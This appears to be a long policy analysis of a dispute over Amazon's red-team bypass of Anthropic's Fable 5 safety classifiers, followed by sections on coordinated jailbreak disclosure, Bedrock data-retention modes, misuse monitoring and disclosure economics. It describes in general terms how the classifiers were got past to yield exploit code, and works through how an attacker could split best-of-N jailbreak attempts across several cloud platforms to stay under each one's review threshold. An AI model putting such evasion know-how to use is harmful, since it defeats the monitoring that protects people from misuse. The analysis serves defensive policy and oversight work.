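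The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge a bypass by what it produced in the test or by what the model could produce if the same trick worked more widely. Anthropic's answer relies on how it set up the classifiers, which deliberately block many requests it considers harmless to create what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should still be inside this margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic said Amazon's technique got only this far and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

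This is plausible, but the published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A better test of the officials' worry would be to apply the same technique to flaws that other models cannot find and count how often Fable 5 finds them. Anthropic may have run such a test, but it has not published the results.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that the behaviour was not a bypass, because people who defend software need a model that can repair flaws and check the repairs. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs but that this was far from dangerous information. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls.

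The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. She had read it, but Anthropic had chosen her to do so. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

The exploit code is the hardest part of the finding to dismiss. In a follow-up post, Anthropic says that its classifiers should allow benign uses such as fixing simple vulnerabilities, but that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So at least one of Amazon's results seems to be of a kind that Anthropic says it blocks, even if the exploit gave an attacker nothing new.

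The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. In Insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek version of a Reuters report, the White House adviser David Sacks claims that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national-security threat. These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, but it could have paused the model, and it evidently thought the finding too minor to justify that.

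### What changed before the model returned

Anthropic trained an improved classifier with help from the government. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other wordings an attacker might try.

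Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. This supports Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. She had also predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, but the 99% figure counts against that.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its export controls had treated as inadequate.

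Herzog's post gives AWS's account of the repair. She writes that AWS's AI Red Team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, and that the latest guardrails further reduce the risk of misuse. She does not mention the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. She says the guardrails' main purpose is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Finding minor, known flaws is much less serious than that, but AWS has not said publicly how serious it considers the original finding.

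Herzog also tells customers that Fable 5 automatically falls back to Opus 4.8 when a guardrail blocks a request. On Bedrock, the fallback happens only if the customer has set it up. A customer who read only the post could expect an answer from Opus 4.8 and get a refusal instead.

The dispute also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to begin work on a shared scale for grading jailbreaks, and Anthropic published an early draft. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor adds up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria to get an initial level. Assessors can raise this level if the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

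The table applies the draft criteria to Amazon's finding. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the public accounts, not an official score.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's tests on other models are right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several programs, but apparently one kind of task |
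| Ease of weaponisation | How little work an attacker needs to do to use it | Simple prompts, followed by manual work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Easy, especially after the press described it |

Under the draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and the finding is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led the government to restrict two models would get that rating. Officials could object that Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute and built its main argument into the first criterion.

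There is still a good reason to compare a jailbreak with existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers greatly, but finding it now adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform that connects security researchers with companies, for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it would create a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to give officials more access to some models before release. Some of these commitments directly address the problem in June, since a host with an urgent finding should now be able to reach someone at Anthropic at any hour, but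 they don't require the host to report to Anthropic first.

### What Amazon publishes about tests of outside models

Fable 5 is unusual because the public learned that the host had tested it and roughly what the host found. Amazon's general safety documents mainly cover its own models, which are only some of those it sells. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which sets out how it manages severe risks, applies to frontier models that Amazon develops. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but focuses on Nova, Amazon's own family of models. A Bedrock customer therefore can't assume that a model from Anthropic or DeepSeek has gone through the process that Amazon describes for Nova.

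For some outside models, AWS gives customers tools but leaves more of the work to them. When it added DeepSeek-R1 as a managed service in March 2025, it recommended that customers use its guardrails, which can block offensive content and remove personal data (Ramel, 2025, *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails*). The advice is useful, but customers would need test results to know which guardrails R1 needed most. The recommendation also does little to protect people outside the customer's company, because a customer who wants to misuse the model has no reason to turn the guardrails on.

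The results of the Fable 5 test went to Anthropic and, by most accounts, to US officials. Herzog gave customers a general assurance, without scores or a description of the method. Withholding those details is reasonable while a flaw is unfixed, but a customer who has built a security product on Fable 5 would later want to know which legitimate tasks the new classifier is likely to block. AWS could publish that information without explaining how to get past the safeguards.

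Microsoft and Google are in a similar position to Amazon. Both sell Fable 5 and are working with Anthropic on the severity scale. If either finds a jailbreak, it could use the shared scale to tell Anthropic how dangerous the jailbreak is, but it would still have to decide what else to do.

### A host's choices after finding a flaw

Software security has a long-established practice for such situations, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits a limited time for a fix before publishing, so the maker can't keep the flaw secret forever by ignoring the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe a traditional embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected parties privately. Since 1988, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has received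 reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and helped to publish advisories once the fixes are out.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a similar proposal for AI by 34 authors. Researchers would fill in a standard report, developers would promise not to sue those who act in good faith, and a central body would pass each report to the companies affected. Part of the case for a central body is that flaws often transfer between models, and that so many products contain AI models that a researcher cannot know everyone who needs a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body that would grade the severity of each jailbreak, notify developers and governments at the same time, and pay the finder. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's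 existing process, though it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

These proposals mainly concern independent researchers. A host has a contract with the developer, controls its own service and often has a financial interest in the result, so it has more options and more complicated motives than an independent researcher.

Every version of coordinated disclosure includes telling the developer, and a host should do this almost immediately. Longpre and Appel want each report to include the system tested, the time of the test, instructions for reproducing the flaw, the policy it violates and, for harmful answers, how often they appear. That frequency would have been particularly useful in June. A prompt that works half the time is a different problem from one that works once in 500 attempts, and the public accounts don't include how often Amazon's technique succeeded.

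Telling the developer about a problem may not be enough if the developer ignores the report or disputes the problem's severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A large host would have better contacts, but the developer might still disagree with it. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers, says they listen but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

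A host should often tell other developers too. AWS sells models from several companies and can run the same prompts on all of them, so it is well placed to check whether a flaw in one also appears in others. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's and Moonshot AI's models could produce the results in Amazon's report. Both companies needed a warning if those results were dangerous, while harmless results would have been a reason to treat the report on Fable 5 as less urgent. Confidentiality terms in contracts may stop a host from telling one developer about another's model. Anthropic's new channel for cyber jailbreaks lets reporters tell other affected companies, but its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more restrictive.

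While the developer works on a fix, the host can add its own safeguard. Like a temporary workaround in software, this fits coordinated disclosure well because it protects people without revealing the flaw. AWS could, for example, put an extra filter in front of Fable 5 on Bedrock, though no public account mentions whether it did so in June. Such a filter would not have protected users of Anthropic's apps or other clouds, and a hurried one would probably have blocked a lot of legitimate programming work, as even the more carefully prepared classifier did. A host's filter makes most sense when the flaw is specific enough for the host to recognise in a request.

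Delaying or withdrawing the model is a much stronger response. Before launch, a host can delay without telling the public why, and the developer has reason to cooperate because it wants the sale. After launch, withdrawal disrupts customers and alerts attackers to a problem, even if the host gives no reason. Coordinated disclosure does not forbid withdrawal, which may be the only responsible choice for a severe flaw with no quick fix. But Amazon could have removed Fable 5 only from its own service, and users could have switched to another cloud. If the flaw really was a national-security threat, Amazon would have needed Anthropic or the government to act as well. For the minor flaw that Anthropic described, a temporary filter or a short delay for new customers would have been more proportionate.

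Both proposals also allow for involving others before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that confidentiality agreements should let researchers notify governments, and their clearinghouse would alert officials and developers simultaneously. So Amazon could speak to officials and still be consistent with coordinated disclosure. The problem was how the warning reached them. Jassy took it to the Treasury Secretary, and the government issued its order about a day later, before Anthropic and the officials had agreed on how serious the flaw was. Security researchers began testing Amazon's claims during that time, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, but they had very little time to finish.

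Amazon would have done better to send the technical report to CAISI and Anthropic together, with the results from other models and a proposed date for a fix. CAISI had the skills to test the safeguards and eventually did. Amazon could still have called senior officials if there were signs of an attack in progress. Sending the report this way might not have prevented the export controls, given how little some officials trusted Anthropic, but the officials would have had better evidence when they decided.

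The traditional embargo also needs some adjustment for hosted AI. Software makers often have to wait for customers to install a fix, but an AI developer can update a classifier on its own service without users doing anything. Anthropic had its new classifier ready in a little over two weeks, so an embargo of several months would usually be too long. But the embargo should last until every host has the fix. Updates can reach Bedrock and the other clouds late, as the August change to the biology classifier did, and publishing the flaw early would expose customers still waiting for the fix. This approach doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can update the downloaded copies.

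A host should therefore publish its findings last, and usually leave out the exact prompts. In June, Anthropic described the technique in general terms on the night of the shutdown, and Moussouris soon gave more detail, weeks before the improved classifier was ready. This did little harm, since Fable 5 was offline and both Anthropic and Moussouris thought the technique harmless. Once the fix was in place, Amazon could have published an edited version of its report, with success rates and the results for other models, so that outside experts could check Anthropic's assessment.

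## Who receives usage data from a hosted model

Amazon discovered through testing how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The prompts and outputs that a service stores also record attackers' attempts to find a jailbreak, so whoever can read this usage data may discover a problem that nobody has reported. AWS first told Bedrock customers that Anthropic would receive this data for Fable 5, but later said that Anthropic would not.

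### Why single requests are not enough

Stored prompts and outputs can reveal attacks that Fable 5's classifiers may miss. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and data extortion campaigns are also hard to recognise until someone looks at many requests together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

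Thieves also steal the credentials of Anthropic's business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own, so a monitoring system has to compare the requests with the account's normal behaviour.

Even a company that stores everything can miss an attack spread over several platforms. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt. An attacker who sends 240 variations has about a 91% chance of at least one success. Suppose also that every platform investigates any account that sends 100 near-identical requests within 30 days. If the attacker opens one account each on Anthropic's own service, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and sends 60 variations through each, no platform investigates and the chance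 of success is still about 91%.

A threshold of 50 would catch this attacker, but also many programmers who test their software by sending the same prompt with small changes. The platforms could add up their counts instead, but they would have to know that the four accounts belonged to the same person. If the attacker used different names and payment cards, the best clue would be the similarity of the prompts, and only someone with access to all the prompts could compare them.

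Usage data can also help a developer prepare its next model. If Anthropic can see how people used Fable 5, it can test the successor against the attacks they tried and check how often the classifiers block harmless work. It is reasonable to expect Anthropic to do this, but the practice isn't documented. Anthropic says it stores the data to look for patterns of misuse, and it doesn't explain how the findings affect the risk assessment of a later model. If it gets no prompts from Bedrock, it learns how people use Claude mostly from customers on other routes, who may behave differently from the banks and hospitals that chose Bedrock for its privacy.

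### How Bedrock's rule changed

Before Fable 5, developers received no prompts or outputs from Bedrock. In early June 2026, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated and said it neither stored prompts and outputs nor shared them with developers. But it said it might share "classifier metrics", which presumably means figures such as how often a classifier flagged a type of content.

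Fable 5, which launched on 9 June, had very different terms. Customers could use it on Bedrock only after choosing a setting called provider_data_share, which let AWS store their prompts and outputs and share them with the developer, Anthropic. According to AWS's launch post, Anthropic required 30 days of storage and human review, and would also require the storage for future models of similar or greater capability. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". On its retention page from that month, AWS also told customers that their prompts and outputs would go to Anthropic.

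Anthropic, however, said on its support page that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a researcher at the cloud security firm Securosis, noticed this in the week of the launch. He suggested that both companies could be right if AWS held the data and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there, but neither company had put that in writing.

AWS now says that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today" and calls provider_data_share a legacy setting. This does not establish whether Anthropic read any Bedrock prompts in the summer. It may never have done so, since Anthropic had already said on its support page in June that the data stayed in AWS. If Anthropic read none, AWS asked customers for a permission that nobody used.

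The new rule appeared between 5 July and 1 September 2026. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reports that on 5 July, when Fable 5 was back on Bedrock after its June withdrawal, the model still accepted only the provider_data_share setting. By 1 September, in its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS required a different setting, aws_review, under which Amazon's own staff review the data and the model's developer receives nothing. A day later ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded in *Customer Content Not Used to Train Base Models* that AWS had removed a reference to the data processing addendum that governed transfers to Anthropic. The entry only summarises the terms, but it fits the other dates.

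AWS's documentation gives no reason for the change. The *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, with entries up to 24 August, does not mention that AWS introduced the retention settings in June or that it revised them.

Customer pressure is the most likely explanation. Help Net Security reported in September that the 30-day rule had stalled regulated buyers, because accepting Anthropic as another company with access to their data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention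 policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. It is also possible that AWS and Anthropic never finished building a way to share the data, and that AWS corrected its documentation to match.

### How the retention settings work

Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, which limits what AWS may do with their data. The modes are ordered from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer allows |
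|---|---|
| none | AWS stores no prompts or outputs |
| default | The model's own policy applies; AWS may store data for safety purposes, and the developer does not receive it |
| aws_review | AWS may store data and its staff may read it; the developer does not receive it |
| provider_data_share | AWS may also share data with the developer, which it currently does not do |

Each model has a list of modes it accepts. Fable 5.2 accepts only aws_review and provider_data_share, so Bedrock blocks any request to it under a stricter mode. Opus 4.8 accepts all four modes, including "none", so AWS stores nothing from it even when the customer has allowed more.

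A customer can set a mode for a whole account in one region, or for a single project in that account. Either setting can be "inherit". Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and applies the first setting that isn't "inherit". The table shows what happens when software in one project calls both models.

| Project setting | Account setting | Mode that applies | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
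|---|---|---|---|---|
| aws_review | none | aws_review | Works; AWS stores the data for up to 30 days | Works; AWS stores nothing |
| inherit | aws_review | aws_review | Works; AWS stores the data for up to 30 days | Works; AWS stores nothing |
| inherit | none | none | Blocked | Works; AWS stores nothing |
| none | aws_review | none | Blocked | Works; AWS stores nothing |

A security team might not expect that an account-wide setting of "none" (top row) still lets someone with the right permissions allow storage and human review in one project. To prevent that, the company needs a separate policy that restricts which modes its staff can choose. AWS publishes a template for one.

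A mode applies only in the region where the customer sets it. Classmethod also found that two of Bedrock's interfaces kept separate account settings. The developer had allowed data sharing on one in June, but the other was still set to "inherit" in July, and Fable 5 would not run through it.

AWS is less clear about which requests its staff may read. AWS says on its retention page that it may review data from "any request" to a model such as Fable 5. It says on its abuse-detection page that people may review only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and it describes the checks on all other traffic as automated. The narrower version is probably closer to normal practice, since nobody could read all the traffic, but a customer with confidential material would want to know which version binds AWS.

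The two companies also state the storage period differently. Anthropic requires the data to be kept for at least 30 days and then deleted automatically, unless there is an investigation or a legal duty to keep it. AWS tells customers it will keep the data for up to 30 days. AWS can meet both terms only by deleting the data at exactly 30 days.

### Other developers and other hosts

AWS applies lighter data rules to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. For all of them except four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It keeps this traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks and does not mention human review. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. As with Fable, AWS does not share the stored data with the developer.

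This protects more of the customer's privacy but depends heavily on the classifier. With Fable, AWS keeps all 60 of the near-identical prompts in the example. Here, the classifier might flag 40 and miss 20. Those 40 would be enough for AWS to see that something was wrong, but if the jailbreak worked because the classifier missed it, the successful prompt would be among the 20 that AWS did not keep.

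The same 30-day requirement applies to Covered Models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic says that data stored on Google Cloud stays with Google. It doesn't say who keeps the data on Foundry, only that customers set retention for a whole Azure subscription, which groups a customer's services. A company with zero data retention must therefore create a separate subscription to use Fable. Bedrock is more flexible, because a customer can use Fable and Opus in one project and AWS will store data only from Fable.

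| Service | What the company stores by default | Who may read it | Does the developer receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Anthropic's own service or Claude Platform on AWS | All traffic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, usually after a flag | Yes |
| Fable on Bedrock | All traffic | AWS staff | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic | AWS mentions only automated checks | No |
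| Fable on Google Cloud, managed by Google | All traffic | Anthropic does not specify | Anthropic says the data stays with Google |
| Fable on Microsoft Foundry | All traffic | Anthropic does not specify | Anthropic does not specify |

Anthropic publishes more about its reviewers than AWS does. According to Anthropic, its staff cannot read stored conversations by default, only a small approved group can carry out reviews, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. AWS's pages on retention and abuse detection describe no comparable controls for Amazon's reviewers. AWS may well have them, but a customer who moves from Anthropic's service to Bedrock cannot learn from those pages what they are.

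### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which the customer stores the data. According to Help Net Security, more than 100 customers contributed to the design, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These were large companies that wanted to use Fable, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller customers need.

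Under EFS, the customer keeps 30 days of prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated software searches the data for signs of serious misuse. On Bedrock and on Google's version of Claude, the cloud company runs this software and keeps the data in its own environment. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans, but she quotes no schedule for them.

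If the software finds something suspicious, it produces an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. (In AI safety, the term usually means a structured argument that a system is safe.) According to Help Net Security, the alert contains no prompts or outputs. The customer's security team can look up the conversations in its own storage and decide what to do. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read those conversations.

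With EFS, Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copies, but the customer has to store everything for 30 days and pay for the storage. Anthropic expects that cost to be insignificant. It describes EFS as compatible with zero data retention, which is true only of what Anthropic and the cloud company keep.

EFS entered public beta in the week of 23 November 2026. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Foundry to follow. It is not yet open to all customers, and those who are eligible receive instructions on how to join.

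Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until they move to EFS. AWS offers this on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which it will store all their traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic has therefore accepted, at least temporarily, that it may miss patterns of misuse among these customers. They are probably less likely than anonymous users to attack anyone, but someone could still steal their credentials.

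EFS should work well against such a thief, because the customer is a victim too and wants to stop the attack. It is weaker if the attacker works in the customer's security team, or if nobody reads the alerts. It may also miss attackers who space out their requests, but this is hard to judge because, as Help Net Security notes, Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period the software analyses at once. And if the software examines each customer's storage separately, it cannot link the parts of an attack spread across several customers' accounts.

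### What Anthropic can still learn from Bedrock

When AWS does the review, Anthropic could still receive less revealing information, such as the number of requests that classifiers flagged or the names of suspended customers. The companies have published very little about this.

| Information | What the companies have published | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | AWS does not share them today | Whether Anthropic saw any in the summer of 2026 |
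| Flags and counts | In early June AWS said it might share classifier metrics; its November text does not mention them | Whether AWS still shares them, and in what detail |
| Confirmed attacks | Nothing specific | Whether AWS tells Anthropic about a jailbreak that its reviewers find |
| Customer identities | AWS consults Anthropic on exemptions from storage | Whether Anthropic learns who is behind a flagged or suspended account |
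| EFS alerts | Turow says that Anthropic gets an alert without the related data | Whether this applies on Bedrock, and whether the alert identifies the customer |

Reports do not quite agree on who receives EFS alerts. In September, Help Net Security wrote that the signal goes to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads it. In November, Turow told Metz that Anthropic would get an alert too. Anthropic may have changed the design, or the earlier report may have meant that nobody there reads the conversations behind the alert. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would get alerts from Bedrock, where the entire data flow is supposed to stay with AWS.

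If AWS reported that biology flags on Bedrock had doubled in a week, Anthropic would know that something had changed, but not why. The cause could be a new jailbreak or an update that made the classifier block more harmless questions. To find out, Anthropic would need some of the prompts or a description of them from AWS's reviewers. To repair a classifier, it would also need an example of a harmful prompt the classifier missed, though AWS could write an equivalent one that contained no customer data.

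A name would let Anthropic check whether someone AWS had suspended also had an account on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic probably learns some names from requests for zero data retention. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility and sent them to their Anthropic representative. By late November, AWS had tied eligibility to EFS and was sending them to their AWS account team instead. Anthropic probably still knows who these customers are, since it also takes applications for the arrangement through its own form. But they are large, well-known companies, and Anthropic has much more reason to worry about the customers it doesn't hear about.

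AWS does not always know who is using the model either. Many Bedrock customers are software companies that build Claude into their own products. AWS knows the account holder, but the requests may come from thousands of people whom only the software company can name. One user's 60 jailbreak attempts would reach AWS mixed in with other users' requests. AWS holds account holders responsible for what their users send, so an investigation may depend on how well the software company knows its users.

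### Customers' objections

Many customers had chosen Bedrock because AI developers could not see customer data there, and the June terms for Fable 5 upset them. Some of their objections became weaker when AWS took over the review.

US health organisations need a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data for them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a Reddit user who had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would offer one through Bedrock. Under the present rule Anthropic receives no prompts from Bedrock, so a second agreement should be unnecessary. A hospital would still have to check that its agreement with AWS covers Amazon storing data for 30 days and its staff reading it, which earlier Claude models did not involve.

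Some customers cannot let any outsider, including staff at Anthropic or Amazon, read certain material. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only cleared staff may see. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes Anthropic as saying that many customers want the reviewer to be "one of their own". EFS allows this, but customers who are not eligible for it must accept AWS's review or use a model such as Opus 4.8.

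European customers had to consider data protection law. If Anthropic could read the data, it became a sub-processor, a further company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. According to Securosis, the consequences included amending contracts, updating records and reviewing the legal basis for each use. Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. One German user wrote on Reddit that the terms would be a deal breaker.

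Keeping the data in AWS removes the need to treat Anthropic as a sub-processor for those prompts. It gives much less protection from the CLOUD Act, because Amazon is also an American company. With Fable, the authorities could demand up to 30 days of stored prompts, whereas no prompts were stored with earlier Claude models. EFS would help more if only the customer controlled the keys, although the monitoring software would still need some way to read the data.

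Where the data is stored can also be a problem for European customers. AWS stores it in the region that processes the request, and Bedrock can send requests to other regions when it needs capacity. At launch, AWS offered Fable 5.1 on Bedrock through one routing option for the United States and another that could use regions worldwide. A European company that chose the worldwide option could therefore have its prompts stored outside Europe.

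Farris's broadest objection was that AWS had given up its neutrality. Customers had paid for a host that stood between them and the developers, and he wrote that without this Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Another Reddit user quoted by InfoQ replied that Anthropic would use the data to detect misuse and would not train models on it. Anthropic made the same promise, but Farris objected to the developer having access at all. AWS's later change addresses this objection better, since Anthropic no longer receives the data. However, AWS still stores the data because Anthropic demands it, so Bedrock is not fully neutral.

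He also complained that AWS had introduced data sharing without warning, and that its documentation didn't explain how customers would learn if a model's retention rules changed. The rules changed within three months, this time in the customers' favour. Customers can check for further changes by using Bedrock's newer interface to look up which modes a model accepts. AWS says the older control interface doesn't provide this information, so companies that use only that one have to keep checking the documentation.

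## Why each side discloses or withholds

Anthropic published more than 300 pages about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1, yet AWS sold models from both companies. What a company gains or loses by sharing what it knows can help explain such differences. Economists have studied these incentives for decades, usually by asking when a seller who knows a product's quality will tell the buyer.

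### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose three developers offer their models to a host, and each has run the same safety test. The scores, on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The host knows the three scores but not which model got which, and it offers better terms for models it thinks are safer. If nobody discloses anything, the host treats every model as if it scored 0.5, the average. The developer whose model scored 0.9 therefore shows its result to get better terms. The other two models average 0.3, so the developer whose model scored 0.4 shows its result too. The host can then work out that the last model scored 0.2, even if its developer doesn't disclose it.

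Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them. If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

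A host can read vague safety claims in the same way. If a developer says only that its model is below a danger threshold, a sceptical host should assume the model is just below it. Such a host would be similarly suspicious of Meta's one-sentence account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1.

Grossman shows that the argument works even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, so it doesn't depend on competition or reputation. It requires that the seller cannot lie, that disclosure is free, and that the buyer knows the seller has the information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion and made the last requirement more explicit. The buyer must be able to check both each result and the claim that the seller has reported everything.

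### When the host doesn't know whether a result exists

When a developer reports no test result, hosts often can't tell whether it has a bad one or never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information even when competitors couldn't use it. One reason is that investors can't be sure the managers have any information to disclose.

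A simple version of Dye's model shows how much a developer can hide. Suppose an AI model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer has a test result with probability p, and the host knows p but not whether this developer has a result. The developer can't fake a result or prove that it has none. It wants the host's estimate of the AI model's safety to be as high as possible.

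Let t be the host's estimate when the developer says nothing. A developer with a result above t will disclose it, and one with a result below t will stay silent. Two kinds of developer are therefore silent:

- Those without a result make up a share 1 − p of all developers, and their models have an average safety of 1/2.
- Those with a result below t make up a share p × t, and their models have an average safety of t/2.

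The host's estimate has to equal the average safety of both kinds together:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.75, the square root of 1 − p is 0.5 and t is 1/3, so a developer hides any result in the bottom third. If p is 0.96, the square root is 0.2 and t is 1/6, so the developer hides only results in the bottom sixth.

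| Chance that the developer has a result | Results it hides | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | Below 0.17 | 80% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

Even if the host is 96% sure that a result exists, a developer can hide the worst sixth of possible results, which are the ones the host most needs to see. As the host becomes more certain that a result exists, developers hide fewer results, but a silent developer becomes much more likely to be hiding something. A host should therefore be more suspicious of silence from a large company with a testing team than from a student who has uploaded a fine-tuned model.

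The value of p also varies from test to test. Anthropic published biology and cybersecurity results for Fable 5, so AWS would notice if a successor came without them. But AWS has much less reason to assume that Anthropic has tested a model with Amazon's own filters.

A host can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a list of every test the developer ran, including those whose results the developer wants to keep private. If the list is complete, the host knows which results exist, and the argument for unravelling applies again. The developer could leave a bad test off the list, so the contract would need to penalize omissions. With p at 0.75, an expected fine worth 0.1 on the safety scale lowers the cut-off from 0.33 to about 0.24. Truthfulness needs enforcement too. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the original unravelling result holds only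 if laws against fraud are strong enough to keep sellers honest.

### Which assumptions fit model hosting

The assumption that results are truthful and checkable fits hosting fairly well for simple tests. A host with its own copy of a model can rerun a multiple-choice test and compare the scores. It can't easily repeat a long trial with expert biologists, so it would have to trust the developer's account or pay for another trial.

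When a claim is too expensive to verify, Grossman suggests offering a warranty against something the buyer can observe. A developer could promise to compensate the host if its safeguards fail. Buyers would then see a partial warranty, like silence, as a sign of low quality. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI companies have offered something similar, giving customers unlimited indemnities to maintain sales.

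But Grossman assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure. A host can affect it, because it chooses the customers and may run the classifiers. A developer that covered every loss would therefore pay for the host's mistakes as well as its own. And no developer could fully compensate the victims of a biological attack.

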